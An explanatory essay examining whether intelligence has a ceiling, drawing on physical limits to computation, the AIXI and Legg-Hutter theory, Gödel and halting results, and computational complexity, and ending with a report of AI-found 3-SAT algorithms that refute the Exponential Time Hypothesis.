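# Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and do many paths lead to superintelligence?

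## What a ceiling on intelligence would mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. I. J. Good was already writing in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design still better machines. The case that superintelligence is coming rests largely on two claims. The first is that nothing fundamental stops artificial systems far short of it. The second is that so many technical paths lead to it that it is likely to arrive whichever account of AI progress proves right. Possible paths include larger versions of today's systems, new methods of learning, and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer.

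If intelligence has a ceiling below superintelligence, no path can lead there. But the absence of such a ceiling wouldn't guarantee a path, because there might be no affordable way to build a system far more intelligent than humans.

A ceiling on intelligence is a level of ability that nothing can exceed. Much of the confusion about ceilings comes from not specifying what "nothing" covers. The limit could apply to any mind at all, any mind with a given supply of matter and energy, any system that uses a particular technology, or any player of a particular game. These limits are very different, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

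### How current systems learn

Nearly all leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable numerical settings. Training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a very large body of mostly human-made data, while an algorithm makes small changes to the settings to reduce its errors. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The network attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The network no longer has to imitate anyone, so it may find a method that no person has used.

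Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning that needs no human examples. Scientific American explains that the game program AlphaZero improves by playing repeatedly against a copy of itself, although its programmers must specify the rules of each game beforehand. The current paradigm for building AI is pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

Progress within a paradigm depends heavily on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the computation has the same effect as three times as many chips. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency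 about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

That figure measures what goes into AI systems, and their ability may not grow as fast. If returns diminish, each step of progress takes more effort than the last, and a tenfold increase in effective compute might yield only one more step of the same size. Genewein and colleagues think steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in ability.

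### AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks and average at the rest. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, respectively. They put Universal AI, or AIXI, at the far end of the range. AIXI is a mathematically defined agent that gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure (average performance over all computable tasks), but no computer can run it.

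Human performance is an awkward benchmark for superintelligence because people become more capable with better tools. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by holding the tools constant. On their account, an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. It also finishes perhaps ten times sooner, or better. That group of experts is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

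Nobody can run this comparison, so it is more a guide to scale than a test, but it does help classify some systems. A system that matches human experts in every domain without surpassing them in any falls between AGI and ASI. A system that solves a problem researchers had worked on for decades but fails at routine office work is not an ASI either.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had offered a looser definition much earlier. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had in mind an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* then distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, sets out:

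- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. It suits work that divides into parallel parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

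Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they would all have the same "indirect reach" even though they suit different tasks at first.

A limit on one of these forms of intelligence may not limit the others. Suppose no possible mind could have a better idea than the best human scientist. A computer could still run very many copies of a mind at that level, each faster than a person, and such a system might well pass the DeepMind yardstick. For this reason Genewein and colleagues call a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at least "when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". The argument is good but incomplete, because extra minds help less when a task can't be divided among them. In the reading guide's example, ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a bit sooner than one person does.

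### What a ceiling binds

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) has the most useful list of ceilings. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wanted to know where recursive self-improvement would stop. In this process, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. He names six kinds of limit, and the last column of the table shows what each implies.

| Limit | What it binds | What would get past it |
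|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Any mind | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | Any mind with given matter and energy | More resources |
| The hardware paradigm | Systems on silicon chips | Another kind of computer |
| The algorithmic paradigm | Neural networks | Another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Systems that lack information about a domain | New data |
| Earlier limits | The particular AI that begins the climb | A different starting point |

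Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that favored its opponent, and it might fail to predict chaotic systems. The resource limit is less absolute but still severe, because the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow.

Only the top two rows describe fundamental limits. The argument that neural networks will level off soon is about a limit of the algorithmic paradigm, and it could be right even if the ceiling for minds in general is far away. It would still weaken the claim that many paths lead to superintelligence, since it would close one of them. Ord draws a related lesson for people on the other side, which is that self-improvement might stall well below the limits of intelligence itself, though they sometimes assume it would continue until it reached them.

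Could the growth of AI so far reveal where the ceiling is? A simple model that Ord uses suggests that it could not. Let A be ability, k the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. The standard equation for growth that levels off is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K). When A is 1 percent of the ceiling, growth runs at 99 percent of its initial rate, so an observer could hardly tell the curve from one with no ceiling. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half. Real progress need not follow this equation, but in general, fast growth today is compatible with a ceiling at many different heights.

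Single tasks have ceilings too, and these are the easiest to mistake for a ceiling on intelligence itself. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and the program in Juul's *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* needed about a second to work out the first move, the hardest one. A player who makes no mistakes always gets at least a draw, and a ten-year-old can learn to play that way. Against that ten-year-old, the most intelligent mind possible would also draw. The headroom, meaning the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible, is zero. This limit comes from the game and implies nothing about how intelligent either player is.

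The ceiling also depends on the game's rules. In *Logical game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a game as mathematics from a game played in the world. In real chess, a player can bribe the opponent or move pieces while the opponent isn't looking. The "logical" game allows only legal moves. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, uses logical tic-tac-toe because truly narrow domains are hard to find elsewhere. So a ceiling on a game does not automatically apply to the real situation that the game resembles.

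Sometimes a ceiling comes from the choice of measure, and the same machine has no ceiling on a different one. Ord gives the example of reliability. The share of correct answers can never exceed 100 percent, but the average time between mistakes grows without limit as that share approaches 100 percent.

### The best program for a fixed amount of computation

In one sense, intelligence certainly has a ceiling. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked whether intelligence has an upper bound, and Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared this to asking whether strength has one. The answer depends on what "intelligence" means, but if the amount of computation is fixed, he said, "there is some smartest one".

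Ord's limit on intelligence per unit of resource can be reduced to a counting argument. Suppose a program is allowed 10^40 basic operations, each chosen from a finite set. The number of different programs is then finite, though too large to write out. Under any standard for ranking them, there is a best program, or several tied for best, and no program with that budget can exceed it.

Christiano thought there was probably no upper bound on intelligence if computation and program length were unlimited. However, he added that for a particular goal, a small box somewhere in the universe that receives information and sends out actions has a best possible pattern of behaviour. Finding that pattern would almost certainly involve simulating every universe in which the box might be, which would take exponentially long or worse, so no physical machine could reach it.

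Counting proves that some program on the list is the best, but it doesn't show how good that program is. It might be barely better than a human expert, or so much better that people could not follow it. The proof also needs a standard for what counts as best, and the main conceptual objection concerns that standard.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, called superhuman AI a myth. He argued that intelligence is many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also doubted that intelligence can expand without limit. Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so he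 thought reason is probably finite too, and he asked what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares cite a similar objection from Ernest Davis and agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress can hit bottlenecks. They argue that people still far outclass chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. A similar gap could open between AI and people, and people could notice it without a universal scale of intelligence.

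Ed Felten, a computer scientist, made the logic more explicit in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major league center fielder is better than Felten at all of them, and is therefore a better center fielder than he is, however the skills are weighted. Similarly, one mind is smarter than another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. This rule can't rank many pairs, such as a squirrel and a person, but it gives "smarter" a clear meaning where it applies. A commenter objected that people know the component skills of center field but not those of intelligence. The DeepMind definition mostly avoids that problem because it compares results task by task, which doesn't require a theory of mental faculties.

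Kelly's argument about engineering trade-offs is better than the one about meaning. He says a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each thing. Machines as a group outperform the human body, for example, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. His prediction could turn out to be right about any one program. It has less force against superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because they let a single ASI consist of millions of instances, so a well-organised society of specialists would qualify. Trade-offs are also tightest when resources are fixed, and a system with far more computation than a brain may achieve both breadth and skill.

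Kelly's point about measurement is partly right. He found no evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, but Ord shows that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength. If a program gains 50 rating points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.33 each year, and neither description is more correct than the other. For the same reason, "ten times smarter than a person" has no agreed meaning, and claims about how far a ceiling lies above people have to refer to what a system can do.

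The chimpanzee comparison shows that one large gap in intelligence opened in the past, but not whether there is room for another, so it does not answer Kelly's question about the limit. Even if intelligence has a limit, that alone is no reason to think the limit is near the human level. Speed has a limit too, and light travels about 25 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter.

For any fixed amount of computation, then, intelligence has a ceiling. How far that ceiling lies above people is a harder, empirical question, and neither Kelly nor his critics had much direct evidence on it. Even if the ceiling is very high, whether any path gets near it depends on particular technologies and their costs. Superintelligence need not come close to the ceiling, because it requires only enough room, and a working path, to get past what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years.

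## Limits from physics

There is a best possible program for any fixed amount of computation, and physics limits how much computation a machine can do. The main limits are the energy needed to erase information, the number of operations a given amount of energy can support, the amount of information that fits in a region of space, and the time signals take to cross a machine.

### The cost of erasing a bit

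Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the energy cost in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a copy. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is

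E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, puts the cost at 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. It is about a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space.

This limit applies to erasing information, and computing doesn't always require erasing. John von Neumann's speculation in the 1950s that every logical operation must use kT ln 2 of energy turned out to be false, according to Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. These operations require no minimum amount of energy. Adding two numbers, for example, is reversible if the machine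 keeps one of them.

A real reversible computer would still have to erase information about its errors in order to correct them. *Bits per joule*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the Landauer benchmark still applies to quantum computers, whose basic steps are nearly reversible, once you count preparing the quantum bits, measuring them and protecting them from faults. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) goes further and treats waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. That is a reasonable description of ordinary chips, but Bennett's result means it isn't a law of physics.

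### What 20 watts could buy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts at about 310 kelvin. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. In Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared this limit with estimates of the computation needed to do what a brain does, measured in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). He considered estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and he gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

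A single arithmetic operation can erase many bits. When a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, it loses at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps usually lose many more. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by 10^15 therefore doesn't show that the brain falls short of the limit by a factor of seven million. The table uses Carlsmith's figures to show how much the gap depends on whether we count operations or erasures.

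| Erasures per 8-bit multiplication | What the count includes | Most multiplications a second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Only the bits missing from the result | 9 × 10^20 |
| 512 | The intermediate steps of an efficient digital design | 10^19 |
| 3,000 | One erasure for each transistor in a digital multiplier | 2 × 10^18 |

The number of erasures can also be far lower than the number of operations. Factoring the product of two large primes takes a lot of arithmetic, but the product has only one pair of prime factors, so a reversible computer could in principle find them without erasing anything. The brain also might not do anything that resembles a chip's arithmetic.

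For these reasons Carlsmith relied more on what neuroscientists know about the brain's hardware. That hardware is wasteful by Landauer's standard, since a typical spike in a cortical neuron dissipates at least 10^10 times kT. He thought it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 operations a second, but he didn't consider this a clean physical bound.

If 10^15 operations a second are enough, a machine at Landauer's limit could do about 2,000 times as much as a brain on the same power, even with the 3,000-erasure multiplier, and nearly a million times as much with the 8-erasure one. The post *Brain Efficiency* gives a reason to expect less. Brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, and ordinary wires and nerve fibres lose energy along their whole length when carrying a signal. In practice, hardware of that kind therefore needs much more than the energy needed for the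 erasures alone. Its estimate doesn't cover superconducting wires.

### A kilogram of matter

Energy also limits speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The maximum rate is therefore

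2E/πħ operations per second

Parallel hardware doesn't raise the total. Dividing the energy among more components makes each of them proportionally slower.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually written as mc²/h for a mass m, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann's reasoning, in part for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

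Lloyd applied the Margolus-Levitin limit to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter in one litre. If all its mass were available as energy (mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules), the machine could perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations a second. It could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. It would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees, and correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, the Sun's entire output. Lloyd thought the packaging problems alone made such a machine unlikely.

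His figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the forces between nuclei and electrons switched the bits, the total would be about 10^40 operations a second. Almost all of these would have to be reversible, because if each erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Landauer's limit therefore constrains machines that erase bits as today's do long before the limit on speed does.

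Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre this gives about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, far above the 10^31 that Lloyd got by counting the states available to hot radiation. Sandberg calculates that even a single hydrogen atom could hold 4 million bits under Bekenstein's bound. No foreseeable computer will come anywhere near it.

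### Delay and heat in large machines

The speed of light limits how large a machine can be if its parts have to work closely together. A nerve signal that travels at 100 metres a second crosses 10 centimetres, most of the width of a brain, in a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine whose signals moved at the speed of light could be 300 kilometres across with no more delay than a brain has. Or it could be the size of a brain and run three million times faster, with delays shortened in the same proportion.

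Sandberg also considers the mind as a whole, which acts over hundreds of milliseconds. He estimates that a humanlike mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before signal delays slowed it down.

Faster components tighten the limit on size. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg requires signals to cross the machine within one processing cycle. The maximum radius is therefore tc/2, where t is the length of the cycle and c is the speed of light. For a one-nanosecond cycle, that is 15 centimetres. A machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly less than the Earth's, could run at only 25 cycles a second.

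Larger machines are possible, but they can't keep all their parts synchronized. Sandberg suggests a hierarchy in which small units work quickly and slower levels coordinate them. Human brains work somewhat like this, since low-level systems handle much of perception and behaviour before we become conscious of it. Delay would matter most for a problem that requires one long chain of steps, each of which needs information from the whole machine. It would matter much less for superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because they compare it with tens of thousands of human experts, who take far longer than a second to exchange information.

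Heat can limit size more severely than delay does. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but radiates it only from its surface. Sandberg assumes passive cooling and a temperature of 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts. If the material gives off 100 watts per cubic centimetre, his rough figure for processors, the radius can't exceed 29 centimetres. At the brain's power density, the radius could reach 2 kilometres.

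Pumped coolant and large radiators would help remove heat, and slower, nearly reversible operation would produce less of it. Running one design based on quantum dots (tiny structures that confine electrons) at 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The slower machine does more computation in total because it can be much bigger. Sandberg concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be hard to build and an asteroid-sized one far easier.

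### Is the ceiling near?

These are all limits on computation, and some researchers have tried to derive limits on intelligence from them. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system on a fixed list of tasks, gives each task a weight, and calls the weighted total I. The crucial step is an assumption, I ≤ αN. Here N is the number of irreversible bit operations the system performs, and α is the most intelligence that one such operation can yield. Combining this with Landauer's principle gives a minimum power P for each unit of intelligence:

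P/I ≥ F kT ln 2/(ατ)

In this formula, τ is the running time and F is the hardware's overhead, meaning how many times more energy it uses than the theoretical minimum.

Perrier defends the assumption by arguing that planning merges possible histories and overwrites memories, both of which are irreversible. But Bennett's result also covers planning programs, so the assumption is safer for practical machines than for all possible ones. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalises. Even if the assumption is right, nobody can calculate the minimum without knowing α, and a better algorithm would raise α.

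*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) improves the accounting by separating the energy used to run a system from the energy used to train it. But it still uses a weighted score over a finite list of tasks, so the score's maximum comes from how the score is defined.

Jeffrey Arle (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that intelligence levels off as it approaches a limit. He calls this "asymptotic intelligence" and argues for it from thermodynamics, complexity theory (the study of how the time and memory needed to solve problems grow with their size) and benchmark results. Thermodynamics supports a ceiling for machines with a fixed supply of energy, at least if they erase bits. Complexity theory shows that some problems are out of reach for any reasoner. But people face the same limits, so neither argument shows that the ceiling is close to human ability.

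The available estimates suggest the physical ceiling is far away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes 10 bit erasures per operation and finds that Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is about three million times the 10^13 or so that chips achieved at the time. The note also estimates that capturing all of the Sun's output would provide about 10^14 times the energy AI was using. The essayist Reginald Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, stresses how severe the physical bounds are but expects that better use of Earth's existing computing resources could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

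Benchmarks are the only part of Arle's case that could show a nearby ceiling, because they measure real systems. But scores on a fixed test have to flatten as they approach 100 percent. In a reply to *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, another LessWrong post, one writer adds that test designers deliberately choose a difficulty that systems won't master too quickly, and that nobody releases a test that systems have already mastered. The writer thinks the curves would look basically the same however fast AI was improving. If scores did level off while chips used millions of times more energy than Landauer's minimum, something other than thermodynamics would have to be the cause.

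All these arguments lack a law that relates computation to ability. Suppose Forethought is right about chips and energy, so that hardware could eventually supply about 10^20 times as much computation as it did in 2025. If each tenfold increase adds one step of ability, 20 steps are left. If ability instead grows in proportion to computation, it could increase by a factor of 10^20. Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs, have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, but that some simple ones have broken down. Even a limit of 20 steps wouldn't settle whether superintelligence is possible, because nobody knows how many steps it would take.

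## Limits from logic and computation

Some limits would remain even if energy and hardware were free. No program can answer certain questions, and for many others every known method takes more steps than a physical computer could perform. No mind can score higher than AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence.

### The highest possible score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published their measure of intelligence in 2007. It scores an agent by the reward it can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate:

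Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here π represents the agent by its rule for choosing each action from everything it has observed so far, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. Each μ is an environment that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and Σ sums over all computable environments. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

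AIXI has the highest score, Υ, because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises Υ. This score is the sum of an agent's expected rewards across environments, with each environment μ weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). AIXI chooses its actions using these weights, which it revises as observations come in. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. Suppose there are only two environments, A with weight 1/4 and B with weight 1/8. Turning left earns 1 in A and nothing in B, and turning right does the reverse. AIXI turns left and scores 1/4. An agent that always turns right scores only 1/8, but it beats AIXI in B.

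The theory also limits how fast anything can learn. AIXI makes predictions using a method developed by Ray Solomonoff. In 1978 he proved that, on a sequence of bits from a computable source, the method's expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest description of the source, however long the sequence is. If that description is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 350. Genewein and colleagues include maximum data efficiency among the limits on ASI that theorists can state precisely.

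No computer can run AIXI, because calculating K(μ) means finding the shortest program that works, and there is no general way to tell which of the shorter candidates will run forever. Hutter also designed a version limited to programs of up to l bits, each run for at most t steps. The computation it needs per action grows as t × 2^l. If l is 300, which is less than 40 characters of text, there are about 10^90 programs to try, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that needs much less computation because it is restricted to a smaller set of possible environments. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining is a rough approximation of the predictor inside AIXI, but they call the theoretical case for reaching ASI with today's paradigm incomplete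 and inconclusive.

Critics of the measure object that its scores depend on the reference computer. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other by running an interpreter, so changing the reference computer changes K(μ) by at most the length of an interpreter. Theorists often ignore this difference because this limit stays the same however complex the environment is. But a 1,000-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^1000, enough to reverse the ranking of many pairs of agents. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of reference computer can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary routine for as long as the routine earns some reward, because AIXI is almost certain that any departure would bring zero reward forever.

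Critics also ask why average performance over all computable worlds should matter to people, who live in only one. The average gives much of its weight to environments far simpler than an office or a laboratory, so an agent might raise its score more by mastering trivial puzzles than by curing a disease. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers could restrict the set of environments, which requires strong extra assumptions, or choose a reference computer that favours some environments over others. AIXI also can't treat itself as part of the world, because no computable environment contains an incomputable agent, although a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this.

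Each version of the measure still has a maximum, but nobody can compute how far above people it lies.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

The "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods of learning or search do equally well on average if every possible problem gets equal weight. David Wolpert proved this for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved it for search in 1997. In a simple example, three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a learner opens two and guesses what is in the third. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and any rule for guessing is right for exactly four of them, so no rule does better than chance if all eight are equally likely.

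The AI researcher François Chollet cited the idea in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, arguing that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. The theorems imply that a learner has to make assumptions and will do badly where those assumptions are wrong. But they give no reason to expect a ceiling near human ability. In a world where all possibilities were equally likely, people couldn't beat the coin toss either, and ten thousand sunrises would be no evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow. The actual world has regularities, and one mind can be better than another at finding them. The weights in the Legg-Hutter measure reflect the assumption that simple regularities are more likely than complicated ones.

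In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg showed how this limits a learner that has to run on a computer. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the predictor at every step and output the opposite bit. The second program therefore generates a computable sequence on which the predictor gets every bit wrong, so no computable predictor can learn all computable sequences. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must itself be roughly n bits long or longer.

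Legg's result rules out a short, elegant algorithm that can learn to predict anything, but it doesn't rule out a large one. Today's systems are very large because training stores a great deal of information about the world in the network's settings. Legg also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, powerful predictors exist but mathematicians cannot prove how powerful they are.

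### Questions that no program can answer

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a program, then it can neither prove nor refute some statements about whole numbers. He constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof from these axioms". If the axioms proved it, they would be inconsistent. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove it, which makes the statement true.

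Alan Turing found a related limit in 1936. Suppose a program H could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) describes two limits on any mind whose reasoning follows a program, no matter how fast it runs. Such a mind could not verify every truth it can express. The paper also sketches a proof that it could not work out, in general, how far ahead its own predictions of a chaotic system stay accurate.

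The halting question can still be settled for many specific machines. In 2024 an online collaboration settled it for every Turing machine (Turing's simple model of a computer) with five internal states and two symbols, started on a blank tape. The ones that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson had built a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour can't be settled using the standard axioms of set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, provided that a somewhat stronger set of axioms is consistent. A mathematician better than any human could settle many cases between those two sizes. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to tell from the known logical limits whether an ASI would have practical abilities such as curing ageing.

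### Do these limits bind machines but not people?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a person's mathematical reasoning follows a program, which corresponds to some set of axioms F. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel statement, but the person can see that the statement is true. The person can therefore do something that F can't, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concluded that the brain must rely on physics that no computer can simulate.

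Most logicians reject the argument. Hilary Putnam had already explained in 1960 that Gödel proved only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true. F can prove this implication too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could check this for a system as complicated as their own reasoning. People also contradict themselves, so the axioms that describe their reasoning may not be consistent. Turing remarked in 1947 that the theorems don't limit how much intelligence a machine can show if it isn't expected to be infallible.

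Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. C. H. Whiteley used the trick on Lucas, with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but this doesn't make them better thinkers than Lucas.

Penrose's 1994 version of the argument assumes that people know their own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a machine. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the ceiling would be on digital computers, not on minds in general. It would limit insight into certain unprovable statements, and an AI without that insight might still be far better than people at science and engineering.

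### Problems that take too many steps

A program could answer many questions if it had enough time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but even among 1,000 users there are more than 10^263 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

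Faster hardware helps very little with searches like these. If a search takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a million times faster can handle an n only about 20 larger, because 2^20 is about a million. Even the 10^20-fold increase that Forethought's figures allow would add only 66.

But 2^n describes the worst case, and real problems often have structure that a clever program can use. The best known guarantee for the shortest-tour problem is roughly 2^n steps, which for 85,900 stops is a number with more than 25,000 digits. In 2006 a team of mathematicians nevertheless solved a problem of that size from chip design, finding a tour and proving that none was shorter. For someone who needs only a good tour, approximate methods often come close to the best answer in a small fraction of the computing time.

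The worst case matters more when somebody has made a problem hard on purpose. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. A computer that tested 10^40 keys a second, one for each operation in Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, would need about 10^37 seconds to try them all. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or get the key some other way.

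### P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that these searches have to be slow. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, every problem in NP has a program that solves it in polynomial time, although that program could still be too slow to use.

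Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Researchers have used it to derive minimum running times for many other problems.

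The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated algorithm that beats the supposed limit. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm needs about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, where O stands for a constant factor. For large enough n, that exponent keeps shrinking as a fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (fragments of text).

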